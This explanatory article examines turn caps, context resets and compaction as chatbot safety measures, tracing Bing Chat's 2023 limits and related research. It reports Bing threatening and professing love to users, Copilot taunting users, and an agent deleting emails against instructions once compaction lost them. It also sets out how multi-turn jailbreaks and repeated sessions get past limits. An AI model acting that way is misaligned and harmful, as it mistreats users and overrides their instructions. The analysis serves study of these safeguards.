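# Conversation turn limits and context resets as chatbot safety measures, from Bing Chat in 2023

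## What a chat limit or reset removes

Some chatbot makers limit the length of a conversation, or clear its history partway through, to keep the chatbot's replies acceptable. The best-known case is Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023. Prakash reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023) that users found it moody within about a week. On February 17, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one user message plus the reply to it, and a session is one conversation, from a blank history until someone ends or clears it.

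### How a chat product builds a reply

The language model behind a chatbot keeps nothing between one reply and the next. Developers learn from Microsoft's *Work with chat completions models* that the model "has no memory", so their program has to send the transcript again with every question. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. One reply therefore takes four steps:

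1. The user types a message.
2. The product puts together one long input: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier turns, any text it has looked up, and the new message.
3. The model reads all of this and generates a reply.
4. The product adds the message and the reply to its transcript, and the model retains neither.

Bing Chat worked this way. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received the user's prompt, the recent conversation history, the system prompt (which Microsoft called the metaprompt) and the top search results. In symbols, with $s$ for the system prompt, $r_t$ for retrieved text, and $u_i$ and $a_i$ for the user's message and the reply in turn $i$, the model draws its reply in turn $t$ from

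$$p(a_t \mid s, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_t, u_t).$$

Everything the chatbot seems to remember is to the right of the bar. Limits and resets delete or replace terms there, or stop the list from growing. They don't change $p$, the model itself.

Some newer services store the conversation on the company's servers, so developers send only the latest message. Anthropic offers this in a test version that drops a conversation five minutes after its last request. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stored conversation as input on each new request.

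The chatbot's own past replies are in that input too. If the third reply contains a false fact or a hostile tone, that reply is part of the input for every later one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 729 replies that GPT-5.2 generated for 150 real conversations and found that 104 of them (14%) wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In one example, a user had received code for one data-plotting method and then asked for a different method. The model copied over a setting that applied only to the first method, which caused a bug in the new code.

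The 14% is approximate because a second model did the flagging and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. In a more informative follow-up test, Huang and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with irrelevant filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the errors recurred in the 96 cases they retested. This result was partly guaranteed, since a false fact can't carry over from a reply that no longer contains it, but it is evidence against the idea that length alone caused the errors. In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologized for the garbage in "my earlier replies", though it had written none of them, because the model treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own.

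Correcting the chatbot doesn't reliably help. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes how, even after the user corrects an early misreading of their request, the mistake stays in the transcript alongside the correction and pulls later replies back toward the misreading.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Text that disappears | Text that survives | What triggers it |
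|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | None until the session ends; then usually all of it | System prompt, persistent memory | A count of turns in one session |
| Daily cap | None | Everything | A count of turns across all of a user's sessions that day |
| Token limit | None by itself; the request fails, or the product truncates | Whatever still fits | The size of the model's context window |
| Truncation | Usually the oldest turns | Recent turns, and the system prompt if the code protects it | The product's code, at a set number of messages or tokens |
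| Reset | Every turn of the session | System prompt, persistent memory | The user, or the product once a cap runs out |
| Compaction | The wording of older turns | A summary, the system prompt, often the latest turns | A token threshold, or a request from the developer or user |
| Limit on persistent memory | Stored facts or past chats | The current session | The user or the operator |

A turn cap must be paired with a reset to clear the model's context, as it was in Bing Chat. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the history. Microsoft explained that it had to clear the context "so the model won't get confused". The daily cap of 50 turns still allowed ten full sessions.

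A model's token limit, or context window, is the most text it can take into account at once, and OpenAI counts both the input and the reply toward it. Developers choose what happens when a conversation exceeds the window. *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the two settings. By default, the request fails with an error. On "auto", the system drops items from the beginning of the conversation, which can go unnoticed, unlike an error.

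Developers using Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit can truncate the chat history by limiting the number of messages or tokens, or by having a model summarize the older part (Microsoft, 2024). Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a narrower form of truncation that clears only old tool results, such as the contents of files the model opened earlier, once the input passes a set size.

Compaction replaces old turns with a summary so the session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons: the conversation has to fit the context window, and response quality "degrades as a conversation grows". Products differ in when they compact and what they keep. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the window. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents,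 found seven that compact at a threshold. One of them, Google's Gemini CLI, compacts at 50% and keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word. OpenAI's version returns the summary encrypted, so outsiders can't check what survived.

In all of these cases, "disappears" means that the model no longer receives the text, though the company may well still have it. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but its conversation objects have no 30-day limit and can carry over between sessions and devices. Persistent memory depends on such storage. If a product feeds saved facts or past chats into each new session, part of what a reset removed comes back with the first message.

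### A worked example

Take a context window of 8,000 tokens, close to the 8,192 of the original GPT-4. The system prompt takes 1,000 tokens, the product reserves 500 for the turn in progress, and each past turn takes 500. That leaves 6,500 tokens for history:

$$\frac{8{,}000 - 1{,}000 - 500}{500} = 13 \text{ past turns.}$$

The first fourteen turns go normally. At turn 15 there are fourteen past turns, one too many, and the product has to do something.

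| Method at turn 15 | System prompt | History the model reads | Total, with the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Present | Turns 2 to 14, word for word | 8,000 |
| Reset | Present | None | 1,500 |
| Summary | Present | 500-token summary of turns 1 to 10; turns 11 to 14 word for word | 4,000 |
| Truncation that starts with the system prompt | Missing | Turns 1 to 14, word for word | 7,500 |

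From then on, the sliding window drops the oldest turn each time a new one is added. Suppose the chatbot gave a bad reply in turn 3. That reply stays in the model's input through turn 16. When it drops out at turn 17, the window still holds thirteen replies that the model wrote while the bad one was in its input. A reset removes the bad reply and those later replies, along with everything useful the user had explained.

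The last row comes from a small programming error. The sample code in Microsoft's guide starts deleting at position 1 of the message list, because position 0 holds the system prompt. If it starts at 0 instead, it deletes the operator's instructions first, and the conversation continues with no visible sign of the change. The old replies, written under those instructions, still give the model a pattern to follow, but by turn 30 they have all been deleted too.

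The content of a summary depends on the model that writes it, and summaries tend to lose restrictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, planted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in the first user message of histories about 100,000 tokens long. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved practically none of these instructions. The summarizing methods did better, but the average retained across all the methods was only 17%.

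The same researchers had an agent suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Wang and colleagues used a fairly small open model here, and they found that shorter histories lose less (on one dataset retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens), so a summary in the 8,000-token example would probably do better. The pattern also holds in real coding sessions, where Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

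Whether a rule carries over into the new context therefore depends on where it was written. The operator's safety instructions are normally in the system prompt, which goes into the new context along with the summary. A restriction that the user typed in turn 1 is part of the ordinary conversation history and can be lost.

A five-turn cap would end a chat well before truncation began. In the example, the fifth reply follows four past turns and needs 3,500 tokens, less than half the window. Windows have also grown. Two of the models that Salle and colleagues tested take a million tokens, which by the same arithmetic holds 1,997 past turns. An ordinary chat will rarely fill a window that large, so any limit on its length has to be set deliberately.

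### Three problems a limit may address

*Unprovoked drift* is a gradual move away from the intended instructions, tone or safety behavior when nobody is trying to cause it. To the extent that earlier replies cause the drift, a reset removes the cause. Microsoft aimed its turn limit at this problem, listing it under "conversational drift" as a remedy for replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. For harmful content and misuse, it instead lists classifiers that flag dangerous text, instructions in the metaprompt, and a requirement to sign in.

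Unlike drift, a *deliberate attack* over several turns can adapt to a limit. The attacker leads the model toward a forbidden answer through messages that may each look harmless. A cap restricts how much of this groundwork fits into one session, and a reset erases it. But the attacker can start again, paste the useful parts of the old session into the first message of the new one, and plan around a limit once they know its length.

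Another problem is *harm to a user from prolonged use*, such as lost sleep, dependence on the chatbot, or a false belief that the chatbot keeps reinforcing. These effects build up in the person, so clearing the model's input does not remove them, and the user can continue in a new session. Of the tools in the first table, only the daily cap restricts total use, and it counts turns, which are a poor measure of hours. A reset might still help indirectly if the model had drifted into agreeing with whatever the user believed.

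### Why these tools are blunt

A turn cap depends on the number of turns, not their content. A five-turn cap stops a conversation about train times at the same point as an increasingly hostile one, and a conversation that goes wrong in turn 2 can continue for three more turns. Truncation also ignores content, dropping the oldest text whether it is an insult or the user's allergy list. Compaction is a partial exception because, although length usually determines when it happens, what the summarizer keeps depends on the content.

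The harm from indiscriminately deleting a chat's history depends on the conversation. Huang and colleagues judged that 36% of follow-up messages in real chats needed no history, and replies based on only the latest exchange were often as good as replies based on everything. But deleting the whole history made replies substantially worse on average. The extreme case is an agent that uses tools. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that removing all of the assistant's past messages in a simulated telecom help desk reduced success to 0% for every model, because the results of earlier actions were recorded nowhere else.

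Huang and colleagues conclude that systems should select history by relevance and not wait for a length threshold. That is sensible for quality, but a tool that reads the conversation can be influenced by its content. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a second model inferred what the user wanted and rebuilt the transcript around it. When this model could see the assistant's earlier reasoning, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with the unaltered transcript. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap, and the researchers eventually withheld all the assistant's messages from that step. A turn counter avoids this problem because the content of the conversation does not affect the count.

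## The Bing Chat case, 2023 to 2026

### From launch to cap

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. About a week later, Microsoft reported that people in more than 169 countries were trying it and that 71% of them had given its answers a thumbs up.

Meanwhile, some testers were posting hostile replies they had received from the chatbot. It sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and the press used that name for the whole episode. One of the first cases involved Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. Bing came across his tweet while chatting with him and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." *AI #1*, a roundup of such exchanges, suggests that this one "started it all". Another roundup, *Bing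 Unbound*, describes an exchange in which a reporter from The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft. The chatbot claimed that it had controlled its developers' webcams "without them knowing or noticing", which was almost certainly false.

The best-known exchange was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who chatted with Bing for about two hours. He discussed psychology with it and asked about its inner desires. The chatbot declared its love for him and commented on his marriage, telling him "You're married, but you love me" and that he and his wife had "just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner together."

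In its post about the first week, Microsoft acknowledged that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It wrote that the tone problem took a lot of prompting to produce, so most people wouldn't run into it, and it thanked the testers who had kept a chat going for two hours. It said it "may need to add a tool" for clearing the context. By February 17, Microsoft required users to clear the context after every fifth turn and limited them to 50 turns a day.

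### Microsoft's reasons and figures

Microsoft said the trouble had two causes: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes answered in the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend".

The confusion results directly from conversation length, but tone mirroring can begin with the first message if the user is rude and the model replies in kind. Longer conversations make mirroring worse because hostile replies accumulate in the transcript, so clearing the history helps with both problems.

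Microsoft set the cap at five turns, well below the 15 questions at which trouble appeared. It justified the cap by writing that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If "messages" includes the chatbot's replies, 50 messages is about 25 turns. One percent is still 10,000 very long conversations in every million.

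The trouble began at 15 questions, but Microsoft didn't say how many conversations got that far or what share of those went wrong, which is the most important figure. *The new Bing and Edge*, a Microsoft post from February 21, mentions only "a handful of cases" in which long sessions confused the model. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services and answered many users on Twitter, added that most usage was one to three turns.

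In the February 21 post, Microsoft also said it had not foreseen the problem because internal testing would not typically turn up such "long and intricate" sessions. That is a little surprising, because Microsoft later described numerous rounds of adversarial testing before the launch, as well as extensive trials by people who were not trying to break anything. Parakhin called the problem a "genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

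Parakhin remembered it differently three years later. In an April 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, he recalled that early users in India had suspected that people were typing the answers as a prank, and had complained that the chatbot was "gaslighting" them. The first version there used an older model that Microsoft had built with Nvidia, so those complaints are not direct evidence about the GPT-4 version. But they suggest that there were some warning signs before February 2023, which Microsoft either missed or didn't connect with the length of a chat.

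### How the cap rose

Microsoft began to loosen the cap after four days. In the February 21 post, the company raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, and promised 100 per day soon. It also promised to stop counting ordinary Bing searches toward the daily total.

Microsoft managers announced most of the later steps in tweets, which technology news sites preserved, and the sites agree on most of the dates. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns as Microsoft continues to* (2023) and Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) both date the daily cap of 100 turns to February 24. At about that time, the session cap was still six turns, and Microsoft added a turn counter with traffic-light colors under each reply.

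The move to eight turns is harder to date. On March 7 Parakhin apologized because the session cap had dropped back to six the day before, and said it should return to "the normal depth 8", so eight was already standard by then. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, announced the cap of ten in a tweet on March 8. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* quotes a tweet in which he announced the next increase, to 15. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records a further increase on March 14, which is consistent with the move to 15.

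The cap of 20 turns per session began as a weekend trial. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* quotes Michael Schechter, a vice president at Bing, saying the company was testing it "to see how things go". Microsoft kept the cap, then raised it to 30 on June 1, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). The Neowin article dates the trial to mid-March, but late March is the date more often given.

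In November 2023 Microsoft renamed the product Copilot. On January 16, 2024, Schechter answered "No" when a user asked whether free Copilot had a daily limit, but added that the company watched for "scraping and other inauthentic behavior"; CentrumXP (2024), a Polish technology site, reproduced his tweet. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) also reported that the daily limit was gone, but said a limit of 30 images per chat remained. The turn cap was also 30, so the writer may have confused the two.

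On April 2, 2024, Microsoft removed both limits for businesses that paid for a Copilot license. Employees who signed in with a work account but had no license still had 30 turns per chat and 300 chats per day, according to Microsoft's *Features in Copilot*, an undated page from after the April change.

| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2023 | No cap | No cap | gHacks |
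| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Neowin, Digital Trends |
| By March 7 | 8 | 120 | Neowin |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| About March 14 | 15 | 150 | Windows Central, Pureinfotech |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | gHacks |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Neowin |
| January 16, 2024 (free Copilot) | Probably still 30 | No cap | CentrumXP, MSPoweruser |
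| April 2, 2024 (licensed businesses) | No cap | No cap | Microsoft |

Microsoft had traced the misbehavior to sessions of 15 or more questions. Until mid-March, every cap ended sessions before that point, so the calm of those weeks is not evidence that anyone had fixed the model. Ordinary users could have sessions that long again only under the later caps of 15, 20 and 30.

### When the free cap ended

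Microsoft's announcements don't give a date for the end of the turn cap in free consumer Copilot. The cap was probably still there in February, when Microsoft (2024) updated its responsible-AI document and kept the passage about limiting turns. A year later, in *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice*, Microsoft offered every user an "extended conversation" by voice and acknowledged that many people had been hitting limits. That offer would make little sense with a strict turn cap, although the announcement covered only those two features.

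A user's complaint gives a later bound on when the free cap ended. In *New CO-Pilot behavior starting today*, posted on a Windows forum on August 21, 2026, FrancoDT (2026) wrote that until that day he could ask Copilot unlimited questions for free. The cap therefore ended sometime after February 2024, probably by early 2025, though the date is hard to narrow further.

The change didn't reach paying businesses all at once either. On May 10, Zhamatix (2024) complained in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* that Copilot was still cutting off conversations at a company that used the business product. Copilot gave a maximum number of turns as the reason, but chatbots are unreliable sources on their own settings. A slow rollout is one possible explanation, since Microsoft had said the new capabilities would come to its Copilot website before its apps.

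Daily limits returned in August 2026 for a different purpose, and Microsoft doesn't present them as a safety measure. While merging its consumer and business Copilot apps (Fortune, 2026), Microsoft told free users that chat was now "subject to available capacity and limits". Anyone who hits a limit can come back later or pay for a subscription with higher limits. The user FrancoDT hit one after about half a dozen questions, and it locked him out on three machines until the next day.

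### What Microsoft's safety documents list

Microsoft's responsible-AI document of April 2023 lists the turn cap under "Limiting conversational drift", and the February 2024 version repeats the paragraph almost word for word. Both end with a promise to keep evaluating "additional approaches to mitigate this issue". The cap rose from 20 turns to 30 between the two versions, but neither gives the number in force at the time or explains why a higher one had become acceptable.

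Microsoft's (2026) note for individual Copilot users, published on November 10, 2026, no longer includes the paragraph. It lists no turn cap and doesn't discuss drift in long conversations. Instead, it describes an "extended usage notification". Copilot may remind people to take a break after a long period of continuous conversation, and it regularly tells them that AI is not human.

A break reminder is aimed at prolonged use, not at drift: after dismissing it, the user can continue with the whole transcript in place.

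Two other measures in the 2026 note are closer in function to the old cap. Input classifiers now check the conversation history as well as the latest message, whereas the 2023 document mentioned only search queries, chat prompts and generated responses. Microsoft can also still interrupt a chat, now based on its content. When Copilot detects signs of suicide or self-harm, it disengages from the conversation and shows crisis resources.

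### Why Microsoft relaxed the cap

Users wanted longer chats. Microsoft gave their feedback as the reason for the first increase, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media. Parakhin ran a Twitter poll on whether to keep the limits at 5 and 50, raise them to 6 and 60, or go higher. None of the 64 voters wanted to keep them, and 94% wanted more than 6 and 60. People who follow a Bing manager on Twitter are not typical users, but Microsoft didn't need a representative sample to learn that the five-turn limit was unpopular. Demand explains why the company wanted to raise the cap, but not why it thought it could.

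Parakhin gave a technical explanation, writing that in long conversations there was "a tagging issue" and the model was "confused who said what". In the text that a chat model reads, markers separate the user's words from its own. If the model fails to distinguish the speakers, it treats an argument as text to continue, and the most likely continuation is more arguing. Some users exploited this by being rude or strange for several turns, until the model began to predict the user's next line instead of replying. Parakhin wrote that "Refresh will solve it", which would work because a refresh deletes the argument from the text the model reads.

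According to gHacks, Microsoft then improved the tagging in the background and raised the limits in response. This is the only explanation that includes both a fault and a repair, and it fits the confusion Microsoft had described in its first-week post. It can't account for every increase, though, because Microsoft was still "working hard" on a responsible way to bring back longer chats when it announced the first one. Microsoft also didn't publish a test of the model with and without the better tags.

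Computing capacity was also a factor. Parakhin wrote that the main problem was people switching topics while the model tried to continue the old conversation. A second model could detect a change of topic, but running it would take computing capacity and lengthen the waitlist. A turn cap, which he called "not the best way—just the fastest," was a cruder solution that didn't require a second model.

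By September 2023 he no longer described the cap as a safety measure. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", he wrote in a tweet that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced. He called the cap "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start a new chat for a new topic. He must have been exaggerating when he wrote "nobody", since bots evidently needed throttling and about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages in February. But long chats may well have become rarer once Bing was an ordinary product, since the early testers had been exploring a novelty and some had been trying to break it.

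Microsoft also raised the cap in steps small enough to reverse, which was sensible. Parakhin reported on March 7 that the new level "seems to be holding up fine", and Mehdi wrote the next day that progress on quality was "giving us confidence to expand the testing". The weekend trial of 20 turns followed the same procedure. Outsiders can't verify the results, because none of the managers said what they were measuring or what result would have made them lower the cap again.

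Microsoft's feature table weakens the case that newer models explain why the limits were lifted. Microsoft lifted them for licensed businesses on the same day that it gave those customers priority access to GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. But the table shows that they could also use the older GPT-4, and it lists unlimited turns for the whole subscription. Unlicensed employees had GPT-4 with a cap of 30 turns. A safety limit for GPT-4 would have applied to both groups. By the spring of 2024, the cap was mainly a difference between a free product and a paid one.

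Timing is the only evidence that competition led Microsoft to loosen its limits. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, while the cap was rising quickly. The free daily cap ended in the same week that Microsoft launched Copilot Pro, a subscription at the same $20 price as OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus. Microsoft had obvious reasons not to sell a chatbot that ended conversations sooner than its rivals did, but none of its managers gave that as the reason for an increase.

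The better tagging and other fixes are the most plausible reason Microsoft was willing to go past 15 turns in March 2023. Demand and competition probably determined how quickly it raised the limit. The last changes, in 2024, seem to have been made for commercial reasons.

### Was the model undertrained?

In February 2023, some outside observers thought Microsoft was treating a symptom of how Bing's model had been trained. They hypothesized that the model had skipped most of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that ChatGPT had gone through. In RLHF, people compare a model's own replies, and further training makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. The observers thought Microsoft had mainly used fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains a model to imitate sample dialogues.

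The difference would matter most in long chats. A model trained only by imitation does well while a conversation resembles its training examples. Sooner or later it produces a slightly odd reply, which becomes part of its input. The conversation then resembles the examples a little less, so the next reply is likely to be odder. RLHF trains a model on its own output, including its mistakes, so it is more likely to return to normal. ChatGPT had no five-turn cap and often returned to normal after a strange exchange, which is why these observers saw Bing's cap as a crude way to stop errors from accumulating.

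The public evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for the model at Microsoft, described improving its behavior with OpenAI "through fine-tuning" and didn't mention RLHF, but people often use "fine-tuning" to include RLHF. On March 1, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new tone settings involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF two weeks after the cap, but not whether it had used it earlier.

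In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* both repeat the Journal's story, so they don't count as separate confirmation. The Journal relied on unnamed sources at a time when the two companies were competing for customers and OpenAI stood to gain from appearing more careful. Still, the reported warning about "inaccurate or bizarre responses" matches Bing's later behavior fairly well.

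In a 2026 interview that complicates both accounts, Parakhin said Sydney's character "wasn't by accident". His team had put a lot of effort into shaping a personality that was polite but "a little bit on edge", because that "draws people in". In its first-week post, Microsoft had described a style it didn't intend. Both can be true if the team wanted some edge and got far more than it had planned. A model that mirrors tone would also turn hostile more easily if its persona was already edgy.

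Confused speaker tags, insufficient training and a provocative persona could all have contributed, and each would be expected to cause more trouble in longer chats. If the only fault was losing track of the speakers over many turns, a five-turn session should have been almost free of hostility. But a poorly trained model, or one with a provocative persona, could misbehave at any point, given the right message.

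### Failures in short sessions

Roose's two-hour conversation is the clearest example of what a turn cap prevents. It could not have happened in one session under the five-turn limit, and Bing's declarations of love came out of a long exchange about feelings.

Von Hagen's case is weaker evidence for the cap. The model retrieved his tweet about the chatbot's rules through a web search, and that was enough to set off the hostile reply, even without a long conversation. A reset would have removed the exchange from the model's input, but the model could have retrieved the tweet again in the next session.

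Short sessions may also have gone wrong after the cap. In the same post that introduced the turn counter, while the limit was six, Microsoft announced that it had improved chat behaviors that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". Its engineers may still have been working through complaints from before February 17, but if they were also seeing such replies in current chats, six turns were enough to produce them. In the same sentence, Microsoft mentioned behaviors that had "unnecessarily constrained responses", so by then it thought it had overcorrected in some respects.

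The clearest failures came in late February 2024, when users posted alarming replies that Copilot had given to single messages. Free Copilot apparently still had its cap of 30 at the time. One message addressed Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" and objected to having to worship it, and Copilot answered in character, demanding obedience. In another, users asked Copilot not to use emojis because emojis could harm them. It used one anyway, and sometimes went on to add more emojis and taunt the user, including by saying it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft said that people had written these prompts deliberately to get around its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters.

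That defense is fair for the worship prompt, in which the user more or less requested a villain. The emoji case is more interesting because the escalation could happen within one reply. A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next. Once the reply contained an emoji that the user had called dangerous, the most natural continuation may have been text in the voice of a cruel speaker. If so, this was the same kind of feedback that Microsoft had tried to interrupt in long sessions, but it happened within a single turn, so a turn cap could not have stopped it.

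These cases show that long conversations were not the only cause of Bing's hostility. They aren't evidence of how common short-session failures were, because people post the strangest replies they get, and many of them were looking for strange replies.

### No failure rate, before or after

A month later, OnMSFT, a Microsoft news site, wrote that the company had limited conversations and "made more tweaks to the model", and that "this seems to have helped". The public record supports little more than that. Within a few weeks of February 17, Microsoft had capped sessions, adjusted the chatbot's behavior, introduced tone settings with differently trained models, and, according to gHacks, changed how the model kept track of speakers. Any of these changes could have reduced hostile replies.

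News coverage is also a poor measure of how many hostile replies there were. A rude chatbot was a major story in mid-February but a familiar one by summer. The cap changed what reporters could publish, since a five-turn transcript is less dramatic than a two-hour one, even if the model is just as likely to misbehave on any given turn.

Microsoft had the means to calculate a rate that would settle much of this. Its April 2023 document describes a system in which a conversational agent played the user in simulated conversations with Bing, using templates that experts had built. GPT-4 then labeled the results, following guidelines that the company had refined until the labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. The company updated these measurements whenever it changed the product or a safeguard. It also tested on live users. On March 1, Parakhin mentioned that 10% of them were still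 in a control group without the new tone settings.

None of Microsoft's posts or documents on the cap gives a rate of hostile or off-tone replies before or after February 17. The April document describes metrics for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), harmful content and unsupported claims, but gives no results and mentions no metric for drift. The most useful figure would be the share of bad replies at each turn number, for the same version of the model, with and without a reset. It would show whether bad replies were more common at the fifteenth turn than at the fifth, and whether a reset brought the rate back down.

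## What simple probability predicts about capped conversations

A short calculation shows when a turn cap can reduce failures at all. Let $h(t)$ be the chance that turn $t$ goes wrong, given that no earlier turn in the session has. Statisticians call this the hazard and use it to study how long patients live or machines run. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to chatbots. A session gets through $n$ turns without a failure only if it gets through each one, so the chance of at least one failure is

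$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

### One long session or ten short ones

Someone who uses a chatbot for 50 turns in a day, the most that Bing allowed at first, can use them all in one conversation if there is no session cap, but needs ten conversations if the cap is five turns. The failure rates in these examples are illustrative and don't describe Bing or any other real chatbot.

If $h$ is 0.1% at every turn, the chance that the long session goes wrong at least once is $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%. The ten short sessions also total 50 turns, so the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is the same, and the cap has no effect.

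Now suppose $h$ is 0.01% times the turn number, so it rises from 0.01% at turn 1 to 0.5% at turn 50. The 50-turn session has about a 12% chance of a failure. In five-turn sessions $h$ never exceeds 0.05%, and the chance of a failure in any of the ten is about 1.5%.

The second result also depends on how much the reset clears. If persistent memory restored enough old material that every session after the first began at the risk level of turn 11, the ten short sessions would have a 5.8% chance of a failure. If the user pasted the whole transcript into each new session, the risk might keep climbing as if there had been no reset.

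| Illustrative risk per turn | One session of 50 turns | Ten sessions of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% times the turn number | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| The same, but later sessions start at the turn-11 level | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.5% at turn 1, then 0.05% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

So a turn cap lowers the chance of a failure only if risk rises with length and a reset brings it back toward its starting level. Engineers apply the same rule to scheduled maintenance. Auburn University's *Section 9.5 of Ebeling (The Reliability function under preventive maintenance)*, a teaching note on a reliability textbook, explains that maintenance makes a system more reliable only if its risk of failure rises with age, assuming each overhaul leaves it practically as good as new. In one example, a compressor's risk of failure rises in proportion to its age, much like the risk in the second row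 of the table. An overhaul every 30 days raises its average time to failure from 106 days to 485. If the risk were constant, the overhauls would make no difference.

### When a reset adds risk

In the last row of the table, the cap does harm because the first turn is the most dangerous, and the cap makes the user go through ten first turns instead of one. Engineers know this case too. *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, a RAND paper by Denardo and Fox (1966), shows that planned replacement is not optimal while the failure rate is falling.

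Some language models do fail early. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take the smaller reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting. Over 84,540 runs with eight models, about 17% of agents took the smaller reward at some point, including about 6.2% at the first step. The risk at each later step was low.

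Risk stayed nearly flat throughout the run for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and was highest at the start for the Gemini and DeepSeek models. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again late in the run. A reset might help with that late rise but repeat the early peak.

Resetting these agents after every fifth step would give them four first steps. At 6.2% each, those steps alone would carry a 23% chance of failure, more than the 17% for the whole uninterrupted run. The 23% is probably too high, because the 6.2% is an average over very different agents. At any step, the odds of giving in were over eight times as high for agents told to play a child as for "adult" agents. The "child" agents would still be playing a child after a reset, so many of the repeat failures would come from the same agents. Taking a marshmallow is also very different from insulting a user.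 Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a fresh session is the safest point in a conversation.

### After the first failure

A cap can shorten bad episodes without making them rarer, an advantage the formula leaves out because it covers only the first failure. At a constant 0.1% chance of failure per turn, one 50-turn session and ten five-turn sessions are equally likely to go wrong. But if the long session goes wrong at turn 10, the chatbot can stay hostile for another 40 turns, with its own hostile reply in the transcript. In a five-turn session, at most four turns remain. Users can also end a bad episode by starting a new chat, although someone absorbed in a strange conversation may not want to.

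### Restarting on purpose

For someone who wants a forbidden answer, each new session is another attempt. Say that a five-turn session produces the answer 5% of the time (again an illustrative figure) and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten sessions succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

With 50 sessions the chance is 92%. The session cap doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can simply start a new session. A daily cap does limit the number of attempts. Bing's cap of 50 turns a day allowed ten full sessions, though an attacker whose method needed only one turn would have had 50 tries. Even at ten sessions a day, an attacker gets 70 in a week, which raises the chance to 97%. A daily cap mainly delays the attacker, which is useful if the company uses that time to notice the attempts and block the person.

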